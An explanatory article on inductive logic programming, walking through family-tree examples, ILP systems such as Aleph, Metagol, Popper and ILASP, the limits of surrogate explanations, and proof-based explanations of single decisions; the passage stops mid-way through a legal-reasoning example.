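# Inductive logic programming and models that explain their own decisions

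## What does it mean for a model to explain its decisions with logic rules?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns if-then rules, written in formal logic, from examples. Most other methods store what they learn as numbers. A trained neural network, for instance, is a long list of weights, and a reader can learn very little from them about why the network gave one answer and not another. If the rules an ILP system learns also make its predictions, anyone can trace a prediction back through the rules that produced it. This has been part of the field's appeal from early on. *ILP turns 20* (Muggleton, De Raedt and colleagues, 2011), a retrospective by seven ILP researchers, lists human-interpretable explanations among the field's key goals.

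### Facts, rules and entailment

A family tree is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, use one with nine people, labelled a to i. Here the same people have names with the same initials. Iris is the mother of Adam, and Adam is the father of Ben and Clara. Ben is the father of Dora and Emil. Clara is the mother of Fay and Gus, and Fay is the mother of Hugo. In the notation of logic programming:

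```
mother(iris, adam).   father(adam, ben).   father(adam, clara).
father(ben, dora).    father(ben, emil).   mother(clara, fay).
mother(clara, gus).   mother(fay, hugo).
```

`mother` and `father` are predicates, which name relations between objects. A predicate can also name a property of one object, as in `tall(ben)`. Variables start with a capital letter and stand for any object. A predicate together with its objects or variables is an atom, and an atom that contains only objects, such as `father(adam, ben)`, is a fact.

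A rule has the form "head if body". Programmers write `:-` for "if" and a comma for "and":

```
parent(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
parent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

The head atom holds whenever every condition in the body holds, whichever people replace X and Y. So the fact `father(adam, ben)` and the upper rule together entail `parent(adam, ben)`, meaning that if they are true, it must be true as well. Nothing in the family tree entails `parent(ben, adam)`, and ILP systems usually treat whatever they cannot derive as false. This closed world assumption saves the user from listing everything that is false, but it can also produce wrong answers when data is missing. If the user leaves out the fact about Hugo's mother, the system will answer as if he had none.

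### The learning problem

Deduction starts from rules and works out their consequences. ILP goes the other way, from consequences to rules. The user supplies background knowledge $B$ (facts and rules the learner has from the start), a set of positive examples $E^+$ and a set of negative examples $E^-$. The system has to find a rule set $H$, which most papers call a hypothesis, such that

$$B \cup H \models e \;\text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \;\text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

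where $\models$ stands for "entails". Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, add a condition that stops the task from being empty: the background knowledge alone must not already entail all the positive examples. The formulation has lasted. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (2026) poses the problem in the same form, with the knight's move as a toy case: the positive examples are pairs of squares such as d4 and c6, and the rule set has to define the move.

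Real data contain mistakes, so there may be no acceptable rule set that entails every positive example and no negative ones. Most systems therefore settle for rules that entail many positive examples and few negative ones, as *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) explains. Aleph, a standard ILP system, by default scores a candidate rule by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones.

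Now let the system learn `grandparent`. The background knowledge is the eight facts plus the two `parent` rules. There are seven positive examples: Iris is a grandparent of Ben and Clara, Adam of Dora, Emil, Fay and Gus, and Clara of Hugo. There are eight negative ones, among them `grandparent(adam, ben)` and `grandparent(hugo, iris)`. How a computer searches for the answer is a subject of its own, but a case this small can be done by hand. Try a very general candidate:

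```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z).
```

On this rule, anyone with a child is a grandparent of everybody. It entails all seven positives, since Iris, Adam and Clara all have children, but it also entails `grandparent(adam, ben)`, which is a negative example. One more condition repairs it:

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

In words, X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y. The rules entail every positive example and none of the negative ones. Suppose Gus has a daughter, Nina, and the user adds one fact, `father(gus, nina)`. The rules now entail `grandparent(clara, nina)`, a prediction about a child who appears in none of the examples.

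However, the step from examples to rule is not a deduction. Muggleton (1991) notes in *Inductive Logic Programming* that the inference is not logically sound, and that in the worst case infinitely many rule sets fit the same data. In the family case, one alternative rule set lists the seven positive examples as facts. It meets both conditions but entails nothing about Nina. Choosing between rule sets therefore requires a criterion from outside logic, and one option Muggleton discusses is to prefer the set that compresses the examples most. Here, that criterion favors the grandparent rule, which contains three atoms, over the list, which contains seven.

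But it works only because somebody supplied `parent`. With just `father` and `mother`, the learner needs four rules, one for each combination (a father's father, a father's mother and so on). These rules contain twelve atoms, so a learner that simply prefers the shortest program would now choose the list. A learner capable of predicate invention, which means it can create a predicate like `parent` itself, would need only seven atoms, the same as the list. Users can also forbid bare lists of facts. Such restrictions on what the learner may consider are called language bias. Much of what looks like the machine's generalisation therefore comes from the user's choice of vocabulary.

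These worries date from the start of the field. Around 1970 Gordon Plotkin worked out how to generalise clauses (the logician's word for rules) by finding the most specific clause that still covers the given ones. He also proved that, relative to background knowledge, such a clause may not exist in finite form. According to Muggleton, this result led Ehud Shapiro to search in the opposite direction, from general rules to specific ones. Shapiro (1981), in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, defined the Model Inference Problem and solved it with a procedure modelled on Karl Popper's account of science, in which one conjectures a theory and revises it when facts refute it. Both men's systems were very inefficient and handled only small problems. Muggleton named the field in the 1991 paper, though a conference paper with the same title, Muggleton (1990), had come out a year earlier.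 He complained that the learning programs of the day could not represent relations, did not use background knowledge and were limited to a fixed vocabulary. By then an ILP system called Golem was producing rules about protein structure and a satellite's power supply, each in under 30 seconds.

### Rules that predict and rules that imitate

People use the word "explanation" for a whole rule set, and in that sense the grandparent rule explains how the model decides in general. They also use it for the proof of one prediction, the chain of facts and rules that leads to it. For Clara and Nina the proof is short:

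```
mother(clara, gus)   gives   parent(clara, gus)
father(gus, nina)    gives   parent(gus, nina)
both together        give    grandparent(clara, nina)
```

Anyone who doubts the conclusion knows where to look. Perhaps the register has the wrong father for Nina.

Most of the confusion comes from a further use of "explain", in which one model is used to explain another. A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate the outputs of another model, usually one too complicated to read. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one decision about an image, LIME hides patches of the image at random, records how the classifier responds to each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted formula to those responses, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) combines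 LIME with Aleph so that the explanation can include logic rules about how parts of the image relate to one another.

A surrogate's rules look just like the grandparent rule and may even come from the same ILP system, but they don't make the decision they are used to explain. Deleting a rule shows the difference. Without the rule that fathers are parents, the prediction about Clara and Nina disappears, whereas deleting a surrogate's rule doesn't change the image classifier's predictions. A surrogate's proofs may be flawless, but they only prove the surrogate's own outputs. Rule sets and proofs are therefore self-explanations, meaning explanations made of the same rules that made the prediction, only when the rules are the predictor.

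Logic rules learned from the same data as a model may not explain that model's decisions. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) reports an experiment with boosted trees, which are models that add up the votes of many small decision trees. It compares rules learned using LIME with rules that Aleph learned from the same data without LIME. On one dataset, Aleph produced 18 rules, some of which relied on features that the boosted trees rarely used. Those rules would have explained their own predictions if used as a predictor, but they were partly irrelevant as an explanation of the boosted trees.

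Rudin (2018) makes a sharp case against surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If a surrogate agreed with the original model completely, she argues, nobody would need the original, so any surrogate in real use must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time, a person who receives one explanation cannot tell whether that explanation is wrong. The claim that every surrogate in use must be wrong somewhere is a little hasty. An exact equivalent might exist but be far too long to read, and for some neural networks researchers do extract rules that provably derive exactly what the network predicts.

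Her other argument, which holds whatever the error rate, is that two models can produce the same outputs by different calculations. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that mentions only race. A defendant would then be given a reason that played no part in the calculation. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She says COMPAS may well not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, but the tool is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check.

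A model's explanation of its own decisions shows how the model works, but not how the world works, as Rudin also notes. For example, a rule set that predicts re-arrest from age accurately shows how it reached its prediction, but doesn't explain why younger people are arrested more often.

### Four questions about a rule set

Claims that logic rules are "explainable" tend to conflate whether the rule set is readable, whether it matches the model it is meant to explain, whether it is accurate, and whether it holds on new cases. Success on one of these is little evidence of success on the others.

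Logic rules can be harder to understand than their notation suggests. Cropper and Dumančić reprint a rule that Golem learned in the early 1990s for comparing two candidate drugs. It has eight conditions, about which chemical groups sit at which positions and how flexible or polarisable they are. A medicinal chemist can use the rule, but most other people can follow its grammar without understanding what it means. Rudin cites a rule of thumb from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Long rules are therefore hard to follow, but unfamiliar predicates may do as much harm. Only an experiment can show whether having the rules improves a reader's performance, and Donald Michie proposed that improvement as a criterion for machine learning in 1988.

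Whether the rules match the model is in question only for surrogates, and the usual measure is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which surrogate and original agree. Rules that read well don't necessarily have high fidelity. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, trained two neural-network agents to fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse, logged what each agent saw and did, and had an ILP system learn rules from the logs. The rules were easy to read, and one amounts to "turn right when you are carrying a shelf due for delivery and there is a goal cell to the east". The team then computed an activation rate, which tracks how often the rules derive the action the agent took. It rose from around 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%.

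Veronese and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the explanations become more accurate as the agents learn. That is a fair reading of the trend, but the rules still failed to account for most of the agents' behaviour. The measure is also lenient, because when the rules derive two different actions, it counts a match if the agent took either one. Someone who wanted to know why an agent made a particular move would usually find no explanation in these rules, or a wrong one.

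The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* notes that LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same decision can produce different explanations.

Accuracy is also a separate matter, since an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether readable models must be less accurate. According to the same survey, interpretable models usually cannot match complex ones. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that requires a black box.

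Readable output can still fail on new cases. The bare list of seven grandparent facts is readable, explains itself and makes no mistake on the examples, but it is useless for Nina. That failure is easy to see. A less obvious one arises if the learner can build rules only from `father` and `mother`, may not output bare facts, and is not given the two examples about Iris. Three rules then cover all the remaining positive examples, and the fourth, for a father's mother, is missing. Without it, the system will wrongly answer that Clara is not Nina's grandparent. Each of the three rules is true, and every proof built from them is correct, so a reader who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

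## How does a computer find logic rules from examples?

Finding the grandparent rule by hand took two guesses, but only because a person already has a good idea of what a grandparent is. An ILP system has to search through the rule sets it can write, and there are millions of them even for a family of nine people. ILP algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

### Counting the candidates

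Suppose the learner may use only the predicates `father` and `mother` and the variables X, Y and Z. Each predicate takes two arguments, and each argument can be any of the three variables, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible atoms for a rule's body. These atoms can form 18 + 153 = 171 bodies of one or two atoms. Defining the grandparent relation with these predicates takes four rules, and there are about 35 million ways to choose up to four rules out of 171. If a body may have up to four atoms, the number of ways rises to about 11 trillion.

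Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, give a general formula for the largest possible number of rule sets, which amounts to counting rules first and then sets of rules. Let $b$ be the number of atoms available for bodies and $h$ the number available for heads. If a body may have up to $m$ atoms, the number of possible rules is

$$R = h\left[\binom{b}{1} + \binom{b}{2} + \cdots + \binom{b}{m}\right]$$

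and if a set may have up to $n$ rules, the number of possible rule sets is

$$\binom{R}{1} + \binom{R}{2} + \cdots + \binom{R}{n}$$

In the family count, $b$ is 18, and $h$ is 1 because the head is always `grandparent(X, Y)`. In general, $p$ predicates that each take $a$ arguments give $p\,v^a$ atoms when there are $v$ variables, so every extra variable makes the space much larger.

Many of these candidates are absurd. Some contain `father(X, X)`, for example, which would make a man his own father. We can remove them with a language bias that forbids atoms relating a person to themselves, requires X and Y to appear in the body, and requires Z to appear twice if it appears at all. This leaves only 26 of the 171 bodies and shrinks the 35 million rule sets to about 18,000.

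Users often write such restrictions as mode declarations:

```
modeb(2, parent(+person, -person))
```

This line lets a rule body use `parent` at most twice, and both arguments must be people. The plus sign marks a variable that must already occur in the rule, and the minus sign marks one that may be new. Other systems take rule templates, or just a list of permitted predicates with limits on the number of variables, atoms and rules.

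A bias must be strong enough to keep the search manageable, but one that is too strong may exclude the right answer. Cropper and Dumančić consider this trade-off one of the main reasons ILP is not more widely used.

### When one rule is more general than another

A learner can discard many candidates at once if it can tell that one rule is more general than another. The standard test, which goes back to Plotkin, is theta-subsumption. Treat a rule as a set made up of its head and its conditions. A rule $C_1$ subsumes a rule $C_2$ if there is a substitution $\theta$, meaning a consistent replacement of the variables in $C_1$, such that

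$$C_1\theta \subseteq C_2$$

After the replacement, in other words, the head of $C_1$ is the head of $C_2$, and every condition of $C_1$ is also a condition of $C_2$. Take these two rules:

```
grandparent(A, B) :- parent(A, C).
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

Replacing A with X, B with Y and C with Z turns the upper rule into `grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z)`. The lower rule contains all of that, so the upper rule subsumes the lower one. The lower rule does not subsume the upper one. For the heads to match, X must become A and Y must become B. Then `parent(X, Z)` can only match `parent(A, C)`, so Z becomes C. The remaining condition becomes `parent(C, B)`, which the upper rule lacks.

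A rule that subsumes another also entails it, but a rule can entail another without subsuming it. For example, applying the rule that an ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor twice shows that an ancestor of an ancestor of an ancestor is also an ancestor. The short rule therefore entails the longer one, but does not subsume it. Learners use subsumption anyway because no algorithm can decide in general whether one rule entails another. A computer can always decide whether one rule subsumes another, although in some cases this takes a very long time.

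The test extends to rule sets. One set subsumes another if, for every rule in the second, some rule in the first subsumes it. So adding a rule makes a set more general, and adding a condition to one of its rules makes the set more specific. If a rule set entails a negative example, all its generalisations do too, and the learner can discard them untested. If a rule set does not entail a positive example, none of its specialisations do either.

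### Progol and Aleph: start from one example

Stephen Muggleton introduced Progol in 1995, and Ashwin Srinivasan based Aleph on it in 2001. Both systems learn one rule at a time. They pick a positive example and build the most specific rule that entails it, called the bottom clause. Then they search the generalisations of the bottom clause for a good rule, add it to the rule set, remove the positive examples it covers, and repeat with one that remains.

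Take `grandparent(clara, hugo)`, and let the mode declarations allow `father`, `mother` and `parent`, each stepping from a parent to a child. Clara is the mother of Fay and Gus, and Fay is the mother of Hugo. The learner collects everything it can derive about these people within the modes and replaces the names with variables:

```
grandparent(A, B) :- mother(A, C), mother(A, D), mother(C, B),
                     parent(A, C), parent(A, D), parent(C, B).
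```

A stands for Clara, B for Hugo, C for Fay and D for Gus. `father` does not appear, because neither Clara nor any of her descendants is a father. Any rule that requires a father would fail on this example, so the learner never has to consider such a rule.

Aleph now builds candidate bodies from these six conditions. They allow only 64 combinations, compared with about 14 million possible bodies of up to six atoms using three predicates and four variables. Aleph starts with the empty body, which makes everybody a grandparent of everybody, and tries shorter bodies before longer ones. Its default score is the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative examples covered, so the empty body scores 7 − 8 = −1. The body `mother(A, C), mother(C, B)` covers only Clara and Hugo and scores 1. The body `parent(A, C), parent(C, B)` scores 7, the highest possible. Aleph keeps this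 rule and stops because no positive examples are left.

With only `father` and `mother` in the vocabulary, Aleph would repeat this loop four times and return one rule for each combination. That works well here, but in general the finished set may be larger than necessary, because Aleph fixes each rule before searching for the next. It also has difficulty learning rules that refer to themselves, and it cannot invent predicates. Cropper and Dumančić add that even experts find it hard to choose good settings for its many parameters. They still describe it as one of the most popular ILP systems, partly because it is a single file that performs well in practice. Aleph can also find relevant constants quickly, such as a particular number or chemical group, because the bottom clause takes them directly from the example.

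### Metagol: fill in templates

Metagol, a system from the mid-2010s, requires the user to supply templates called metarules. The most useful one is the chain:

```
P(A, B) :- Q(A, C), R(C, B).
```

P, Q and R stand for predicates that Metagol has to fill in. It does so by trying to prove the positive examples. Suppose the background knowledge holds only `father` and `mother`, and the example is `grandparent(iris, ben)`. No fact or rule proves it yet. Metagol might first try a simpler template, `P(A, B) :- Q(A, B)`, but no predicate links Iris directly to Ben, so it backtracks to the chain. It now needs some Q that links Iris to somebody, and some R that links that person to Ben. `mother(iris, adam)` and `father(adam, ben)` fit. Metagol records the choices, which amount to this rule:

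```
grandparent(A, B) :- mother(A, C), father(C, B).
```

When every positive example has a proof, Metagol checks the negative ones and backtracks if the rules entail any of them.

Carrying on like this would produce four rules, but Metagol limits the number of rules. It first allows one, then two, then three, and with each extra rule it may also use one new predicate name. One rule is not enough for the family, and neither are two. With three it finds:

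```
grandparent(X, Y)   :- grandparent_1(X, Z), grandparent_1(Z, Y).
grandparent_1(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
grandparent_1(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
```

The predicate `grandparent_1` is Metagol's invention, and a reader will recognise it as `parent`. (Whether such predicates help readers in general is a question for experiments.)

The saving grows with the distance between the relatives. To define a great-grandparent from `father` and `mother` alone, a learner needs eight rules, from the father of a father's father to the mother of a mother's mother. They contain 32 atoms in all. With an invented predicate, three rules and eight atoms are enough:

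```
great_grandparent(X, Y) :- inv(X, Z), inv(Z, W), inv(W, Y).
inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

Another generation would double the eight rules to sixteen but add only one atom to the short program. The top rule has three conditions, so with only the two templates above, Metagol would add a fourth rule that splits the chain into two steps.

The short program also covers all eight combinations, although only three of them occur among Iris's descendants.

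Most early attempts at predicate invention failed. A learner has to decide when a new predicate is worth having, how many arguments it should take and whether to keep it. Metagol's templates settle the number of arguments, and because of the cap on rules, Metagol keeps an invented predicate only if it helps the rule set fit under the cap. Some other systems support invention only if the user declares the new predicate and its argument types in advance, which Cropper and Dumančić say largely defeats the purpose. They also describe an experiment in which Metagol worked through 17 string-editing tasks and kept predicates from the easy ones to use in the harder ones. It solved three tasks that it could not solve when it learned each task separately.

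### Rules that refer to themselves

However long a chain of relatives a rule describes, it has a fixed length. To define an ancestor without recursion, a learner needs one rule for parents, one for grandparents, one for great-grandparents and so on. Iris is four steps from Hugo and nobody in the family is further apart, so four such rules, with fourteen atoms, would get every pair right. They would fail as soon as Hugo had a child. A recursive definition is shorter and has no such limit:

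```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
```

The proof that Iris is an ancestor of Hugo uses the lower rule three times, to go from Iris to Adam, from Adam to Clara and from Clara to Fay. The upper rule then completes the proof, because Fay is Hugo's parent. Metagol can learn the lower rule from the template `P(A, B) :- Q(A, C), P(C, B)`, in which the head predicate also appears in the body. Aleph has trouble here because it learns each rule separately. It needs examples that each rule covers, and a small set may not include both kinds.

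In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used recursion to teach a simulated robot to stack blocks. The training towers were two or three blocks high, and each level required a certain material. The system learned that a tower is either a single suitable block or a suitable block with another tower on top, starting one level up. The rule also worked for four-block towers after the researchers added the fact that wood belongs on the fourth level.

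### Popper: learn from failed guesses

That experiment used Popper, a system named after the philosopher. It searches over whole rule sets and uses each failed one to rule out others. It repeats three stages. In the generate stage, a solver for answer set programming (a logic programming language that handles exceptions, choices and constraints) produces a rule set that meets all the constraints so far. In the test stage, Popper runs the rule set on the examples. If the rule set fails, the constrain stage turns the failure into new constraints for the solver. Popper tries all the rule sets with two atoms before those with three, and so on.

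On the grandparent data, with `father`, `mother` and `parent` available, a run could go as follows. The solver begins with

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z).
```

As in the search by hand, this rule is too general, because it entails the negative example `grandparent(adam, ben)`. Adding more rules can't help, since the bad conclusion would remain, so Popper forbids every rule set that contains this rule in exactly this form. Extra conditions might still help, and Popper leaves those versions in the space. Next comes

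```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
```

This rule entails the negative example `grandparent(adam, ben)` and misses all seven positive examples, because nobody in the family is both a parent and a grandparent of the same person. Popper therefore prunes the rule's generalisations and specialisations. Because the rule covers no positive examples, Popper can also forbid any non-recursive rule set that contains it, with or without extra conditions. Deleting the rule from such a set would always leave a smaller set that covers the same positive examples.

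No other rule with two atoms works either, and Popper moves on to three. Suppose the solver now proposes

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).
```

This covers Clara and Hugo, entails no negative example and misses the other six positives. It is too specific. Further conditions could only make it cover less, so Popper prunes the specialisations. But the rule could still be useful alongside others, and Popper keeps rule sets that combine it with, say, a rule for a father's father. Then the solver proposes

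```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

This passes, and Popper returns it. The four-rule version in terms of `father` and `mother` never comes up, because it has twelve atoms.

Cropper and Morel prove that if the space contains any rule set that entails every positive example and no negative one, Popper returns one with the fewest atoms. This is because Popper tries smaller rule sets first, and its constraints never remove a smallest solution. The space must be finite, which the user's caps on variables, atoms and rules ensure, and every candidate must finish running when Popper tests it. Recursive programs over lists may run forever, so Popper relies on a time limit for them, and the guarantee holds only if the right program finishes in time.

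The restriction to non-recursive rule sets in the second step also matters. If all the positive examples for `ancestor` were pairs two or more generations apart, the rule that parents are ancestors would cover none of them, but the recursive definition would still need it.

The 2020 version also needed examples without mistakes. Later versions tolerate mistakes by minimising the number of atoms in the rules plus the number of misclassified examples. *HyDI* (2026) uses this sum as its cost function.

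The "smallest" rule set is the smallest only in the space that the user defined, and it may not be the best one on new cases. Cropper and Dumančić, who both build such systems, cite work by Pedro Domingos on the idea that the simpler of two rule sets with equal training error probably makes fewer mistakes on unseen examples. They concede that this idea, taken literally, is provably and empirically false.

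### ILASP and FastLAS: rules with exceptions

None of the rules so far can express an exception. Cropper and Dumančić use a standard example. Alvin, Betty and Charlie are birds and can fly. Doris is a penguin, which makes Doris a bird, but Doris cannot fly. The rule that birds fly gets Doris wrong, and adding the condition `penguin(X)` makes matters worse, since it picks out only Doris. The learner needs a way to say "unless":

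```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The condition `not penguin(X)` holds whenever the program cannot prove that X is a penguin. Adding the fact `penguin(alvin)` therefore removes the conclusion that Alvin flies. In the earlier examples, new facts and rules could only add conclusions, and Cropper and Morel's proofs depend on this. Once a program contains `not`, an extra rule can cancel a wrong conclusion, so a learner can no longer treat every rule set that entails a negative example as unfixable.

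ILASP and FastLAS are designed for this setting. The idea is easiest to see in a forerunner, ASPAL, which writes out every rule that the mode declarations permit and attaches a switch to each. Say that a body must contain `bird(X)` and may contain one condition about penguins:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X).
flies(X) :- bird(X), penguin(X).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

ASPAL gives these rules, the background knowledge and the examples to an answer set solver, which searches for the smallest set of switches that makes the positive examples true and the negative ones false. Turning on either the top or the middle rule makes Doris fly. Only the bottom rule, on its own, fits all four birds. The solver computes what each combination entails, including the effects of `not`, so the learner does not need a pruning argument.

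ILASP also begins by writing out all the rules, but one of its versions, ILASP3, feeds the examples to the solver gradually. The solver picks the best rule set for the conditions it has so far. ILASP3 then looks for an example that this rule set fails to cover, works out which choices of rules would cover it, adds that as a condition and calls the solver again. An ILASP example lists atoms that must be true and atoms that must be false, and may include its own background facts. ILASP can also learn constraints (statements that something must never happen) and choices (statements that something may or may not hold). Researchers have used it to learn the rules of Sudoku.

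Writing out every possible rule takes a lot of computation. Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, note that a vocabulary of $h$ body predicates and a single head predicate gives $2^h$ rules, which is more than a million when there are 20 body predicates. They use FastLAS2, a faster system related to ILASP, to learn rules for the symbols that forecasters in north-eastern Italy put on the weather map. In FastLAS2, each example has a penalty that a rule set incurs if it fails to explain that example. The user also supplies a function that scores the predicates in a rule. FastLAS2 looks for the rule set with the lowest total of penalties and scores. A user who finds a predicate hard to read can therefore give it a high score, and FastLAS2 will avoid it unless it explains enough examples to offset that score.

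According to Cropper and Dumančić's comparison, ILASP supports recursion but FastLAS does not. Both guarantee an optimal result. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) cites a proof that learning answer set programs includes the other main forms of ILP as special cases. It also reports that systems combining these learners with neural networks have to restrict the search heavily and still run into timeouts. Many tasks in this literature are as simple as addition and don't use the extra expressive power, so a more limited language would often be better.

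### What the search costs

The search is now quick on small problems with error-free examples. In *ALBI* (2026), Popper solved all 30 tasks in a benchmark of list programs, game rules, spatial puzzles and robot strategies, taking 81.8 seconds on average. The rule sets it had to find averaged fewer than three rules, and the examples contained no errors.

An average time is also a poor guide to how long the next problem will take. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) lists Popper's learning times for a group of one-dimensional puzzles, where the learner must work out how one row of cells turns into another. Popper solved some in a second and spent a full hour on others. A preprocessing step that removes candidate rules before the search begins cut the time for one puzzle from 1,252 seconds to 253, but another still took the full hour.

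Some of the wasted effort comes from duplicates. These two rules mean the same thing:

```
great_grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, W), parent(W, Y).
great_grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, W), parent(W, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

Only the names of the two people in the middle differ, and the number of such copies grows quickly as rules get more variables. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025) show in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* that finding every copy is computationally hard. They use a faster test that always keeps at least one version of each rule but misses some duplicates. Adding it to Popper cut the solving time in one case from more than an hour to 17 seconds. Improvements like this raise the limit considerably, but the number of possible bodies still grows exponentially with their length.

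The method also requires work from the user. In the block-stacking experiment, Borys and Stepanova chose the predicates, decided which three relations the system should learn and in what order, and wrote a separate language bias for each. They divided the task this way because learning it all at once would have made the search space too large. Learning and planning together then took a few seconds per task. The system needed 243 examples to get all three relations exactly right, or 77 when the researchers picked the examples by hand. Even so, they warn that Popper may find no solution in reasonable time, or none at all, if the background knowledge is extensive or the bias is loose.

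Choosing predicates well is hard because every predicate enlarges the search space, but only some shorten the solution. Adding `parent` to `father` and `mother` raises the number of candidate rule sets in the opening count from 35 million to about 846 million. But it also cuts the smallest solution from twelve atoms to three, so a learner that starts with the smallest candidates will reach it almost at once. Without `parent`, a learner that cannot invent predicates has to get through every smaller size before it reaches the twelve-atom solution. An irrelevant predicate such as `tall` also enlarges the space, but doesn't shorten the solution. A user who doesn't already know roughly what the solution is may find it hard to tell which kind of predicate they are adding.

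## How does a learned rule explain a single decision?

Once an ILP system has its rules, it can explain a prediction without learning anything more. The prediction already has a proof, and a program only has to put it into readable form. In the survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), an ILP system's explanation can include a proof as well as the rules.

### From a proof to a sentence

Suppose somebody asks why Clara is Hugo's grandparent. The explanation starts with the rule that fired:

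```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

The next part of the explanation is the values of the variables. The question already sets X to Clara and Y to Hugo, so only Z's value, Fay, is new. With these values, the conditions become `parent(clara, fay)` and `parent(fay, hugo)`. The family data lists only fathers and mothers, so each condition needs one more step, which uses the rule that mothers are parents. The proof ends at two facts that the user supplied, `mother(clara, fay)` and `mother(fay, hugo)`.

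To turn the proof into English, a developer writes a template for each predicate, such as "X is a parent of Y", and the program fills in the names to produce sentences such as "Clara is a grandparent of Hugo, because Clara is a parent of Fay and Fay is a parent of Hugo." *Explanation as a process* (2021) builds a dialogue from such templates, using a toy example about animals and plants. A user who asks why Bella tracks down Bobby learns that Bella is a carnivore and Bobby is a herbivore. The user can then ask about one of those conditions to see the next level of the proof, or ask what "tracks down" means to see the general rule. This lets users read only as much of a long proof as they ask for.

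### Why not?

Explaining why the system did not draw a conclusion is harder, because there is no proof to show. Suppose the data includes Nina but does not record who her parents are, and the system answers that Clara is not her grandparent. To explain this, it has to go through the ways a proof could have succeeded. There is only one `grandparent` rule, and Z could be any of the ten people. The first condition fails for eight of them, because they are not Clara's children. It holds for Fay and Gus, but the second condition fails for both. A helpful explanation leaves out the other eight: "Clara's children are Fay and Gus, and there is no record that either is a parent of Nina." If there were more rules for `grandparent`, the explanation would have to cover each of them.

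The system's answer is wrong because Gus is Nina's father, but the explanation's "no record" accurately describes the gap in the data. Under the closed world assumption, the system treats missing facts as false, so a careless template would print "Gus is not Nina's parent", which is a false statement about Gus. Without the assumption, the system could only return "unknown". The "no record" wording also lets a reader use the failed conditions as a list of facts to check, and adding `father(gus, nina)` would reverse the decision.

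Missing facts can support positive conclusions too. The proof that Alvin the bird flies depends partly on the absence of any proof that Alvin is a penguin, and an explanation should list that absence among its reasons.

*Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) instead contrasts a decision with a near miss. The method makes a minimal change to the rule behind the decision, then looks for people who satisfy the changed conditions but not the conclusion. For instance, reversing the first condition of the grandparent rule makes X a child of Z. Clara and Ben now satisfy both conditions, since Clara is a child of Adam and Adam is a parent of Ben, but Clara is Ben's sister, not his grandparent. The paper measures how near the miss is by counting the variables whose values changed. Two changed here, from Fay to Adam and from Hugo to Ben. The contrast shows a learner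 of the concept that the direction of the first step matters, but it would not help someone asking about Clara and Nina.

### When there is more than one proof

Add a rule that defines having a child:

```
has_child(X) :- parent(X, Y).
```

The system can prove that Clara has a child using either Fay or Gus, so it will still reach that conclusion if the user deletes `mother(clara, fay)`. If it prints only the first proof it finds, the one using Fay, a reader may wrongly think that the conclusion depends on her.

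When a decision has several proofs, the shortest is enough for a reader who just wants a reason, but a reader who wants to contest the decision needs all of them, because refuting one leaves the others valid. The full list can be very long. A rule with ten conditions, each provable in two ways, has 2^10 = 1,024 proofs. A more compact option is to report the facts that appear in every proof. If the rules contain no exceptions, removing any one of these facts removes the conclusion. Clara's case has no such fact, so no single wrong entry about her children could make the answer wrong.

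### Suggesting verdicts in Italian criminal cases

In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) describe a program meant to support legal experts during criminal trials in Italy. They translated articles of the Italian Criminal Code into answer set programming by hand, because the wording of the law is fixed and there is nothing to learn. ILASP then learned further rules from past verdicts.

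In one of their examples, the user enters that Carlo caused Beatrice a skin lesion, that a skin lesion is a physical illness, and that Carlo intended to harm her. The hand-written rules, without the conditions that check who is a person, are:

```
illness(Z)          :- physical_illness(Z).
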